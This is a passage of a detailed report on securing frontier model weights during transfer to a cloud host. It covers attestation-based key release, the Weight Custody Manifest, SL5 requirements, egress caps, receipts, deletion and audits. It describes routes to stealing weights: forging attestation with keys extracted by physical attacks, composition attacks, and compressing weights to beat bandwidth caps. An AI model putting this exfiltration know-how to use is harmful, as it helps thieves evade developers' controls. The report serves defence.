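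Developer A's approvers would sign the release policy, which contains the manifest hash, the accepted measurements, Host B's account and an expiry date. They can't approve a specific key pair because it is created at start-up, days after they sign. The policy covers every restart until it expires. Anyone who can add a measurement to the policy can release the weights to software they choose, so each change to it should need as many approvals as a new transfer.

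Attestation doesn't establish where a machine is. Developer A could record the identities of the chips Host B has installed in Norway, perhaps after an inspection, and accept only those, but a server would produce the same evidence after being moved to another country.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing software vendor OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification that proposes a format for policies of this kind. It has not reached version 1.0. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Help Net Security that confidential AI today protects the customer from the model, whereas WCM "protects the model from the customer".

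In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique explains the manifest format. Each manifest identifies a model's weights and carries a policy, which lists the measurements of the approved serving software and the evidence the hardware must supply. This can include evidence from a GPU as well as from the main processor. The builder, which made the model, and the custodian, which operates the key-release service, both sign the manifest. If Host B were the custodian, it would run the service that decides whether to grant its own request for the key, so Developer A would need to keep that role or give it to an independent party.

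When a server requests the decryption key, the broker sends a single-use challenge and checks the evidence, the measurements, their freshness and whether the certificates have been revoked. It then encrypts the decryption key with a temporary public key in the evidence, which stops the borrowing attack described above.

The broker must also know in advance which manifest to accept. An attacker could write a manifest for Developer A's weights that lists his own software as approved, then validly sign it with two keys he made himself. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, the broker therefore stores the identity of the genuine manifest and doesn't rely on a manifest the requester supplies.

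WCM also limits how long a release lasts. A server must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving and wipe the key, so Developer A can cut off Host B by refusing the next renewal. If servers renew every six hours, one that renewed at noon can run until 18:00 even if Developer A revokes its permission at 12:01. A ten-minute interval limits the wait to ten minutes, but a fault in the key service lasting longer than that would stop every server running the model.

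Renewal depends on the server's software behaving correctly. The Agentic AI Foundation article notes that operators need a suitable time source, presumably because a host that slowed the server's clock could stretch six hours into a week. It also cautions that a Python program can mark a key as wiped while the key is still in memory.

OPAQUE has offered only limited evidence that the system works. Its public demonstration runs the broker and the protected server as one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique's own run released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. A set of 91 tests also passed, but Help Net Security notes that they use synthetic certificates and don't check GPU signatures. The tests show that the program follows the rules as written, but not whether real chips would keep the weights secret.

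OPAQUE says that it has also run the exchange on real hardware, namely an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. No independent laboratory appears to have repeated those runs. A standard H100 has 80 GB of memory, so Developer A's 2 TB checkpoint would need at least

2,000 ÷ 80 = 25

of them for the weights alone. A run on one GPU doesn't test how the system handles a model that takes up 25.

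No developer has publicly said that it uses WCM to protect its weights. Anthropic has the closest connection to the format, through its acquisition of OPAQUE in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). OPAQUE's statement on the deal, quoted by Dumitrescu in *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic*, lists WCM among the projects it has contributed to. But according to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026), Anthropic wants the technology to make AI agents' work more secure, which is a different use from protecting weights. Anthropic's competitors would also have to adopt WCM, and they may hesitate now that Anthropic owns the company behind it.

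Hosts are starting to offer the underlying method without WCM. In October 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave announced that customers can require valid attestation evidence before a key service releases a secret or a program runs. Customers can also keep the keys to their stored data in their own key service. Developer A could build most of NVIDIA's sequence on such a service. However, the announcement is CoreWeave's description of its own product, and it names no developer that uses the service for frontier weights.

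### What valid evidence leaves open

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. If Developer A approves an image that includes a function for exporting the weights, a server running that image will still pass attestation. An accidental flaw is more likely than a deliberate export function. For example, a bug in the program that reads customers' requests could let an attacker copy parts of memory by sending a specially written request. The measurement would still match because the attack happens after the server has started and received its key. Developer A therefore needs to review the image closely and leave out everything the server doesn't need.

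Flaws in the chips' firmware are harder for Developer A to find, because the manufacturers write it. After a manufacturer announces a flaw and releases a fix, the verifier can refuse machines that still run the old version. Until then, a vulnerable machine produces valid evidence. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in their research agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, that even the most advanced systems of this type depend on dozens of components, and that a compromise of any one of them can expose the weights.

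Someone who can open the server can also attack the encryption that protects data sent from the processor to the memory modules. Academic researchers published several such attacks in 2025. In two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, they recorded the encrypted traffic by placing a small device between the processor and a memory module, using equipment that cost roughly $1,000 or less. The processors they attacked always encrypted the same data at the same address to the same bytes, and from these repetitions the researchers worked out the private key that a machine uses to sign its attestation evidence.

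With that key, an attacker can sign false evidence on an unprotected computer. The evidence would contain the approved measurement and a fresh random number, so the key service would encrypt the checkpoint's key to a public key the attacker chose. Help Net Security notes about WCM that a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key is authorised or was extracted by an attacker. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but the theft may go undetected.

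Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. That position is defensible when a customer rents a server and trusts the cloud company's guards, but less so when the system is meant to protect the model from the customer, who may have the server in its own building. OPAQUE refers users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

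Attestation makes it considerably harder for Host B's remote administrators, or hackers in Host B's network, to copy Developer A's weights. If Host B itself were willing to open its servers and attack the chips, Developer A would depend mainly on the contract and on physical security at a site it doesn't control.

Refusing a renewal also doesn't stop an attacker from using a key he has already copied out of the server. Re-encrypting the checkpoint with a new key protects only the new encrypted files, because the attacker can still decrypt any old ones he has kept.

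### What the SL5 draft requires of AI chips

The SL5 Task Force sets a higher standard in its draft. It calls for AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer, intercepts data moving between chips or attacks the hardware physically. The main requirements are:

- **Identity.** The accelerator has its own built-in identity, stores keys securely and can produce attestation evidence itself.
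- **Memory isolation.** The accelerator can refuse the host access to its memory, whatever software the host runs.
- **Encrypted links.** Accelerators encrypt the data that they exchange. A model of Developer A's size takes up many chips, which pass intermediate results to each other all the time.
- **Tamper protection.** It covers the processing cores and the memory where data is unencrypted.
- **Authorised code.** The accelerator runs only programs that an authorised party has signed.

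Together these would let data stay encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, which would decrypt it, do the calculation and encrypt the results before the host could see them.

The SL5 Task Force judges that current chips don't meet this standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, so an attacker who breaks the protection on an Intel or AMD processor may also get at weights on the GPU beside it. The Task Force also notes that SL5 explicitly includes physical attacks, which commercial manufacturers leave out of their threat models.

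An attacker could also steal weights by combining signed programs. Suppose Developer A has approved one operation that copies data between areas of the accelerator's memory, and another that sends the contents of the output area to the host. Both are necessary and harmless in normal use. An attacker who controls the order of operations could use the first to copy weights into the output area and the second to send them to the host. The SL5 Task Force calls this a composition attack and says current systems have no mechanism to prevent it.

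The draft describes two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator isolates its own memory without relying on the main processor, and its firmware attests to the whole sequence of tasks. The other is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of these can leak weights, alone or in combination. A developer could do the second without a chip manufacturer's help, but the software would probably become more complicated.

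Newer hardware may close part of the gap. CoreWeave plans to use NVIDIA's third generation of confidential computing. CoreWeave says this will cover processors, GPUs and the NVLink connections between GPUs, including on a Rubin system due in its cloud in the last quarter of 2026. It intends to start with dedicated servers for selected customers. In its announcement, CoreWeave does not claim that the technology resists physical attack. Because security features take years to build into a chip, the SL5 Task Force urges developers to approach manufacturers while a chip's architecture is still under discussion.

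### Secure weight modules

Some researchers favour a separate device for the most valuable models. Gekker and colleagues at RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations describe a secure weight module, which would hold a model's weights and do all the calculations with them inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would protect weights as a hardware security module protects keys. The module would accept requests and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

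The agenda draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked the module eighth in importance among priorities for AI security, and the wider use of confidential computing fourth. The module isn't among their ten most cost-effective priorities.

The module's expected benefit comes mostly from its simplicity. A confidential virtual machine still has an operating system, drivers and a lot of other general-purpose software, any of which may contain a flaw. The module would have only fixed hardware that carries out a short list of operations. Gekker and colleagues think it might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU with billions of transistors. They also suggest using modules in national security settings where existing protection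 isn't good enough, and in international agreements that require countries to show where a model is running.

Developer A would then send a checkpoint to Host B by loading it into particular devices, after attestation had shown that each device was genuine and correctly configured. Host B could run the model and plug in or unplug the devices, but even its most senior administrator could not obtain the checkpoint files.

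Nobody has built such a module for a frontier model, and several parts of it don't yet exist. Existing hardware security modules contain fairly simple chips, whereas this one would need something close to a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues propose a chip that can run models but not train them. One area of its memory would accept the weights once, and a separate area would hold inputs, intermediate values and outputs, with only fixed pathways between the two. An independent monitor would check that the chip was performing valid operations.

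The enclosure would have to erase its contents when it detects an attempt to open it. It would also have to resist attackers who measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic signals to infer what it is calculating. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for security modules, covers tamper resistance but doesn't explicitly address attacks by states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against such attackers would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. They expect the complete module to be several years from production.

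Performance is another obstacle. The agenda suggests a target of less than 10% slowdown, and according to it, designing a fast enough accelerator will probably be harder than adding the security features. If Host B needed 1,000 ordinary accelerators to serve its customers and the secure ones were 10% slower, it would have to buy about 111 more, since 1,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1,111. Developer A's researchers also couldn't train the model or study its weights inside a device that only runs it, so they would still need copies on other machines, with whatever protection those have.

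Maintenance would also be awkward. A firmware update changes the module's measurement, so the verifier needs the new value but must never accept a false one. Engineers also need to find out why a module has failed, and ordinary diagnostic tools often copy memory, which could expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest signed error reports that contain no information about the weights. They also ask who should create and hold the modules' keys. The chip manufacturer usually does this for today's trusted execution environments, but developers or governments may want a different arrangement for a device meant to withstand attacks by states.

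Even a perfect enclosure has to let answers out, and someone could use them to train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation. The module could reveal less by returning only the few most likely next words instead of a probability for every word, by withholding the model's written reasoning, or by adding a little random noise. It could also monitor for suspicious patterns of questions. Each measure would probably make the model somewhat less useful to honest customers. Gekker and colleagues say that decades of research made it safe to let outsiders use a key locked in a hardware security module, and that AI has no equivalent research yet.

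## Moving the files, confirming receipt and deleting old copies

Developer A's key service can refuse the key to any machine that fails attestation, but Developer A still has to move 400 encrypted files from California to Norway, either over a network or on drives. Both methods leave extra copies on transfer servers, drives and backups, and somebody has to account for all of them before the transfer is over.

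### A network link or a drive

Over an approved link of 100 gigabits per second, the checkpoint would take

(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 160 seconds.

A courier who takes 24 hours from door to door moves the same data at an average of about 185 megabits per second. Filling a fast drive adds roughly an hour, and reading it at the other end adds another. That delay is tolerable for a transfer Developer A makes a few times a year. Carrying more drives doesn't lengthen the trip, so a courier with 100 of them would deliver 200 TB in the same 24 hours.

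The choice between a network and a physical drive depends largely on who could interfere. An attacker anywhere in the world can probe a network gateway, and anyone who records the traffic can keep the encrypted files in the hope of getting the key later. Only someone who can get near a drive can steal it or swap it for another, but couriers can also lose it. Host B also has to connect the drive to its protected machines, and the drive could carry malicious software. Numbered seals reveal some tampering, and hashes reveal altered files. With either method, the key should be sent separately from the files.

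OpenAI seems to have used a courier to deliver o3's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, reports that a company representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. The account is plausible because the reporter, Joshua Keating, visited the laboratory and interviewed the head of its computing centre, and the laboratory has confirmed that the model ran on its Venado supercomputer. But Vox doesn't name a source for the briefcases, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory appears to have confirmed that detail publicly.

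According to Vox, Venado moved to a secure network in August, three months after the delivery, so the move doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI sent someone in person. The article also leaves out whether OpenAI had encrypted the files, who carried the keys, and what happened to the storage devices afterwards. Those details matter at least as much as the armed guard, who could prevent a robbery on the road but not the later theft of a readable drive.

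### The SL5 draft's enclaves

The SL5 Task Force would require physical media for large transfers of the most sensitive models. Its draft describes a network for developing, training and internally running models that is not connected to any outside network. The network may join several sites over encrypted lines. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data.

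Within that network, a Weight Enclave is an isolated group of machines that holds protected models and does all the work that needs their weights, such as training, fine-tuning and answering requests. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and two enclaves may not have a direct network connection. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and any transfer that exceeds the limit must go on encrypted physical media. If Developer A had one enclave in California and another in Norway, a courier would have to carry the 2 TB checkpoint between them.

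The Task Force wants this limit to hold even if other defences have failed and nobody has noticed the attack. It acknowledges that the method works only if a model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. Staff can send out less data by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or by summarising results inside the enclave first.

The rule creates a problem for developers that train one model at several sites. Each site computes corrections to the weights, called gradients, and the sites combine them before continuing. For Developer A's model, a full set of gradients could be as large as the checkpoint. If the sites exchanged gradients every 10 seconds, they would make 8,640 exchanges a day, while a daily courier would allow only one.

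The Task Force accepts that its rule may make training across sites infeasible or require very different methods. It speculates that sites could use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and exchange gradients on physical media once a day. It also leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and asks for evidence. If such connections are safe enough, the case for requiring couriers is much weaker.

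Developer A's transfer to Host B fits poorly into this design. The SL5 network can't have outside connections, so a copy that serves customers over the internet can't be on it. The Task Force mainly has in mind a developer whose best model does research inside the company. Developer A could keep such a model in an enclave and send Host B only models it judges don't need SL5 protection.

### Egress limits

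An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model, which makes the weights slow to steal because they are so large. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed strict upload limits for the servers that run a model. Developers would set the limit at the minimum that legitimate customers need, and compress the model's answers to lower that minimum.

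With a cap of 1 megabyte (MB) per second, copying Developer A's checkpoint would take

(2 × 10^12 bytes) ÷ (10^6 bytes per second) = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days. With a cap of 100 kilobytes (kB) per second, it would take 231 days.

The lowest workable cap depends on how much data customers receive. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user generates ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kB. A million such users need 30 GB a day, an average of roughly 350 kB per second. At that rate, a thief would need 67 days to extract the checkpoint, even using all the capacity and leaving none for customers.

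If each user also generates one 1.5 MB image a day, the servers must send about 1.5 TB daily, and a cap at that level would let the whole checkpoint out in 31 hours. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce the finished images or speech, so that the language model's servers need only enough capacity for its own output.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of outgoing data. Its security systems monitor for unusual bandwidth use and can block suspicious traffic. The company expects to lower the limits over time, until even a thief with extensive access to its systems would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected. Setting up the controls also forced the company to learn how data was leaving its internal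 systems.

Anthropic hasn't published the limits. It redacts some details of its current protections from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from calculating how long a theft would take.

A cap only delays a thief, so its value depends on whether anyone notices the theft in time. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If the chance is 1%, a thief who needs 231 days finishes undetected with probability

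0.99^231 ≈ 0.10.

With their own assumption of 0.1% a day, the probability rises to 0.79, so a developer with poor monitoring would probably lose its model even with the tighter cap.

### Compression and the time needed for theft

A thief can also steal the files faster by compressing them. Brown and colleagues tested how far someone could compress a model and still repair most of the damage with some further training. This training would be too much trouble for a company that only wants to run a model cheaply, but not for a thief who would otherwise have to train one from scratch.

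Their best-supported result comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model that normally uses 16 bits per parameter. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% as many as in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to 14.

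The damage was greater than the test score suggests. The model's average loss on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct token about a third less probability than before.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. But Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or whether this one needed more repair.

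The paper also suggests that an attacker could compress Meta's Llama-3-70B 160-fold. Brown and colleagues compared the compressed numbers with the originals and found little error, but they didn't run full evaluations of what the compressed model could still do, so the 160-fold figure is best treated as a hypothesis.

The next table applies these compression rates to Developer A's checkpoint. No comparable test on a trillion-parameter model appears to be public, so the quality of the result is unknown.

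| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 1 MB/s | Time at 100 kB/s | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 (uncompressed) | 2 TB | 23 days | 231 days | |
| 2.26 | 283 GB | 3.3 days | 33 days | Qwen2-7B, large loss of quality |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 40 hours | 17 days | Qwen2-1.5B, small loss on MMLU |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | Llama-3-70B, no full evaluation |

A thief who compresses the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, copies them out at 100 kB per second and faces a 1% chance of detection each day would succeed about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for the uncompressed files. To make stealing the compressed files take 231 days, Developer A would have to lower the cap to about 7 kB per second, far less than a million customers need for text. It should therefore calculate its limits from the compressed size and expect to need better detection as well.

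Making the weights harder to compress seems to help only a little. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to have less correlated weights, and estimated that this raised the cost of compression by 3% to 10%.

### An exception for an approved transfer

A cap low enough to make theft take months would also delay the delivery to Host B. Developer A can send the checkpoint on drives instead, or make an exception to the cap for this one transfer. An hour-long exception at 100 gigabits per second would allow 45 TB to leave, enough for 22 copies of the checkpoint, so Developer A has to limit the exception's route, volume and duration.

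The route should run from one transfer server to one address at Host B, and the two ends should authenticate each other, so that nobody elsewhere in Developer A's network can use the faster connection.

Developer A needs to allow slightly more than 2 TB in case some files arrive damaged. An extra 2% is 40 GB, enough to resend eight files. An extra 10% is 200 GB, enough for an intruder to add a copy of the entire model compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter (144 GB).

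The transfer itself takes less than three minutes, so the exception could last ten minutes and then close automatically. A time limit alone would be too loose, because ten minutes at full speed is enough to move 7.5 TB.

Developer A could also control which files pass through the gateway. The gateway can compute a file's hash, even though it can't recognise weights in encrypted data. If the transfer order lists the hashes of the 400 encrypted files, the gateway can hold each file until it has checked the hash against the list, and refuse any file that doesn't match. An intruder would then have to get the hash of his own file onto the list before the approvers signed the order.

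The approvers should authorise the exception together with the transfer, and no single engineer should be able to widen it afterwards. This arrangement combines ordinary network controls, but no developer has publicly described using it for weights.

### How Host B confirms what arrived

Developer A and Host B could confirm delivery in the following order:

1. Host B checks the signature on the manifest with a public key that Developer A gave it earlier, not one that arrived with the files.
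2. Host B computes the hash of each encrypted file, compares it with the list in the transfer order, and asks for any damaged files again.
3. Host B signs an arrival receipt.
4. Developer A's key service releases the key to machines that pass attestation.
5. Those machines decrypt the files and compare their hashes with the manifest. They reject the delivery if any file is missing, altered or not on the list.
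6. Host B signs a custody receipt with the manifest hash, the order's single-use number, the time, and the machines that now hold the weights.

The arrival receipt shows only that Host B holds encrypted data, while the custody receipt shows that Host B can use the model. If the arrival receipt doesn't come by an agreed deadline, Developer A should withhold the key and find out where the files went.

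Developer A can write its manifest in a common format for signing models, published in 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a software industry group. The format puts the hashes of all of a model's files in one signed list and stores the signature separately from the weights, so signing doesn't change them. A developer can sign with its own private key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that links signatures to online identities and records them in a public log. Developer A would probably avoid the public log for a secret checkpoint, because an entry would reveal to outsiders that it had just signed a model.

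The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes AI developers and cloud companies, published guidance on signing models in the same year. At the first level, signatures let a recipient check that a model has not been altered. More mature organisations link the signatures, so that the record for a fine-tuned model leads back to the original. At the most advanced level, signed statements about a model follow a fixed format, so that software can check them against company policy before anyone uses the model. The linked records would be particularly useful to Developer A if its contract lets Host B make modified versions, because Developer A may have no other way to connect a modified file to the original.

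A valid signature shows where the files came from and that nobody has changed them, but not that the holder is allowed to have them. If a thief copies the 400 files and the manifest from Host B, the hashes match and the signature is still valid. Developer A should therefore keep the transfer order, the contract and any necessary licence with the manifest.

Host B could also sign a receipt without checking anything. To test whether Host B has access to the files, Developer A can send a new random number and ask for the hash of that number followed by the contents of, say, file 217. Developer A computes the same hash from its own copy and compares the two. Because the number is new, Host B can't compute the hash without access to the file.

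### Accounting for every copy

Once Host B has the weights, Developer A should compare what left with what arrived. If three files were damaged and had to be resent, the gateway's log should show 403 files and 2,015 GB sent, and Host B's log should show 403 files received and three discarded. If the gateway's log shows 2,035 GB instead, 20 GB is unexplained. That is too little for the whole model compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, but enough at 0.1 bits, so somebody should investigate. If the weights were sent on drives, Developer A would compare serial numbers and confirm that each drive came back or that a named person destroyed it.

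Developer A also needs an inventory of every remaining copy. Anthropic's security standard for its earlier models called for strict rules on copying weights within the company and for storing them only on approved systems. Under the stricter standard it adopted in 2025, Anthropic says outside partners must keep audit logs and verify integrity. Anthropic hasn't published a procedure for closing a transfer.

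Suppose Developer A is moving its model from an earlier host to Host B. The inventory might look like this:

| Copy | What should happen to it |
| --- | --- |
| Developer A's original | Stays, under its own key |
| Files on the transfer server or drives | Developer A deletes them once Host B has signed the custody receipt |
| Host B's copy | Stays until the contract ends |
| Earlier host's working copy | The host deletes it after the model is running at Host B |
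| Earlier host's backups | The host deletes them or lets them expire by a stated date |
| Modified versions at the earlier host | The host lists and deletes each one |

Developer A's customers could lose service if the earlier host deletes its files before Host B has a working model. Both hosts have custody during the overlap, so Developer A should set an end date for it before the transfer starts.

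Backups can take much longer to disappear. If the earlier host keeps each backup for 90 days and deletes its working files on 1 December 2026, the last backup expires on 1 March 2027. Developer A shouldn't close the transfer before then unless it has another way to make the backups useless.

Modified versions are the easiest to miss. The earlier host may have made a smaller version to save memory, or several fine-tuned ones for particular customers. A search for the original hashes won't find any of them, so the host has to record each version when creating it.

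A forensic watermark could help identify a copy that is missing from the inventory. This is a faint pattern in the weights that records, for instance, which data centre received the copy and when. Brown and colleagues added such a message, 128 bits long, to one layer of a model and recovered it without error after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove the pattern deliberately. Because a watermark changes the files, Developer A would have to add it before making the manifest, and each recipient would need a separate manifest.

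### Destroying keys and deleting files

Destroying a key can make many encrypted copies useless at once, including forgotten backups. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. Developer A has to encrypt each recipient's copy with a separate key, or destroying the earlier host's key would also lock out Developer A and Host B.

Destroying the encryption key doesn't prevent access to the weights if anyone has kept a copy of the key or the decrypted files. Key services often make their own backups, and a server running the model still has the unencrypted weights in memory. The earlier host should therefore also stop the model and restart or wipe its machines. Ordinary deletion may leave data in a solid-state drive's spare memory, so the host should use the drive's own secure-erase function or destroy the drive.

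Attestation can provide some evidence that the earlier host has wiped the key. If the host's machines run software that Developer A has approved, the software can wipe the key and sign a statement that it did so. The statement covers only that machine and that copy of the key, not a copy on a drive that someone removed earlier.

No technical test can prove that no other copies exist. Host B can answer Developer A's challenge to prove that it has a file, but anyone hiding a copy can decline to answer. Developer A therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the inventory, machine logs, the serial numbers of destroyed drives and perhaps an inspector's visit. It should also have the host sign a statement of which copies it deleted, how and when. That statement may help Developer A in court if the model later turns up somewhere.

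Developer A should keep the manifest, approvals, receipts and deletion records after the weights are gone, for as long as the law and its contracts require. These records need protection for the same reason a custody registry does, even though they contain no weights.

### Records and tests for an auditor

An auditor should start from the gateway's logs, the register of drives and the key service's log, because Developer A's transfer orders show only the transfers that somebody authorised. The auditor should pick several large movements of data from these records and ask for the order behind each one. The auditor should then start from the orders and check that each led to matching receipts, an entry in the inventory and an exception that closed on time.

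The standard Anthropic adopted in 2025 calls for plans that include sample checks of its controls in operation and regular independent tests by expert attackers. The SL5 draft includes a NIST control that requires organisations to test, at intervals they choose, whether they can prevent data from leaving. A developer could meet these requirements without testing an authorised transfer from start to finish.

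For such a test, Developer A could make a dummy checkpoint of 400 files filled with random numbers. It would be the same size as the real one, and a mistake would leak nothing. At least one test transfer should succeed, because a system that refuses everything is secure but useless. An auditor could also try the following:

| Test | Correct result |
| --- | --- |
| Submit a valid order for the dummy | The files arrive and both receipts match |
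| Submit the same order again | The key service refuses |
| Submit an expired order, or one with too few approvals | The key service refuses |
| Send the files to an address not in the order | The gateway refuses |
| Add a 401st file | The gateway refuses |
| Keep resending files beyond the 2% allowance | The gateway stops the transfer |
| Change one byte on a drive before it reaches Host B | Host B rejects the file and reports it |
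| Withhold the arrival receipt | Developer A withholds the key and starts looking for the files |
| Copy part of the dummy out at 50 kB per second for a week, without an order | The monitoring staff notice |
| Ask the earlier host to restore a deleted copy from backup | The restored files can't be decrypted |

The slow copy is probably the hardest of these tests to pass. At 50 kB per second, it stays below even the tighter cap and removes about 30 GB in a week, so only good monitoring will detect it. The auditor should agree on the test in advance with one or two senior people, but not with the staff who watch the network.

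Whoever runs the tests should repeat them after any change to the software or its settings. A gateway that blocks a 401st file today will normally block it tomorrow if nobody has changed anything, so a few tests of each rule are enough. People are less consistent, so testing them takes more attempts. If Developer A's approvers would wrongly accept one faulty order in ten, they would still have a 35% chance of rejecting ten in a row (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). With 30 orders the chance falls to 4%, so an auditor judging the approvers needs dozens of faulty orders, spread over enough time that nobody comes to expect them.

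## What a cloud host or other recipient can do after the transfer

Even if every step of the transfer goes correctly and Host B signs its custody receipt, Host B can then do almost anything with the model that Developer A can. It could serve the model to customers whom Developer A has refused, train away its safety behaviour, study its architecture, or copy the files to another building. Attested software prevents some of this, but only as long as nobody at Host B bypasses it.

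Host B could also leave out safeguards that are not part of the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the risk report, states that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but that Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone with the Fable 5 files could therefore run them without the classifiers and have a model at least as unrestricted as Mythos 5.

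### Whose accounts hold the copy

A cloud company's power over a model depends on who operates the copy. If Developer A rents servers from Host B and installs its own software, Host B controls the building, the hardware and usually the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines. If Host B offers the model as its own service, its staff also run the software that handles the weights. If Host B sells access to the model but passes customers' requests to servers that Developer A runs, it may never have custody of the weights.

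Amazon runs other companies' models itself in Bedrock, its service for renting access to them. According to Amazon's documentation as of 2025, the Bedrock team owns and operates a "model deployment account" for each developer in each region. After the developer delivers its model, Amazon copies it into this account, which the developer can't access. This keeps customers' prompts private from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from checking what happens to its weights.

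Microsoft's documentation from the same period describes a similar arrangement on Azure, where Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment, separately from OpenAI's services. Google offered Claude as a managed service, on servers that Google supplied and ran. Google's public pages dealt mainly with customers' data and much less with who could administer the machines holding a partner's weights.

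By November 2025, customers could get Claude through all three clouds, though not all three necessarily had custody of the weights. When Claude became available on Microsoft's Foundry platform, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Microsoft handled access and billing, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic may have rented that infrastructure from a cloud company, so it is still unclear whose building the weights were in.

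### The dispute over Anthropic's security commitments

In 2025, a public argument began about whether Anthropic's hosting arrangements broke a promise. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that its ASL-3 security standard should make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included organised criminals, terrorist groups, "corporate espionage teams" and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's machines. If it couldn't meet the standard, even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights.

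Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably in breach. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, so its weights were probably in many ordinary data centres.
2. A senior executive at either company could get a corporate espionage team into one of them, for instance by having someone alter the access logs.
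3. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running server.
4. Anthropic was therefore not protected against corporate espionage teams at the companies hosting its model.

Habryka guessed there was only a 6% chance that, within a year, Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think an attempt at such a theft was worth the risk. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that it would be a felony and that the damage to a company like Microsoft would far exceed any gain.

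Habryka replied with a hypothetical case in which 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best model, stolen weights raise its chance of having one by 10 percentage points, and it has a 10% chance of getting caught. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the company's value, so the theft is profitable only if getting caught would cost less than 30% of that value. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison for executives. But Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, whether or not they were likely to try, so Hodak's objection doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise.

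Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 2025 change to the policy dealt with the concern. That change excluded "sophisticated insiders", the people who can access systems that process weights.

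Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also argued that the attack was out of scope. He said an insider could work for a partner, citing a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

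The policy's text supports Habryka. The footnote defining the types of insider is attached to the words "internal employees". In the change log of the later edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the exclusion partly by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft".

Karnofsky then narrowed his position, saying he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He considered a partner's other staff to be in scope, even if they could physically reach the machines. He believed Anthropic was well protected against these staff, but said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. On this reading, the question is whether staff without authorised access could get the weights out.

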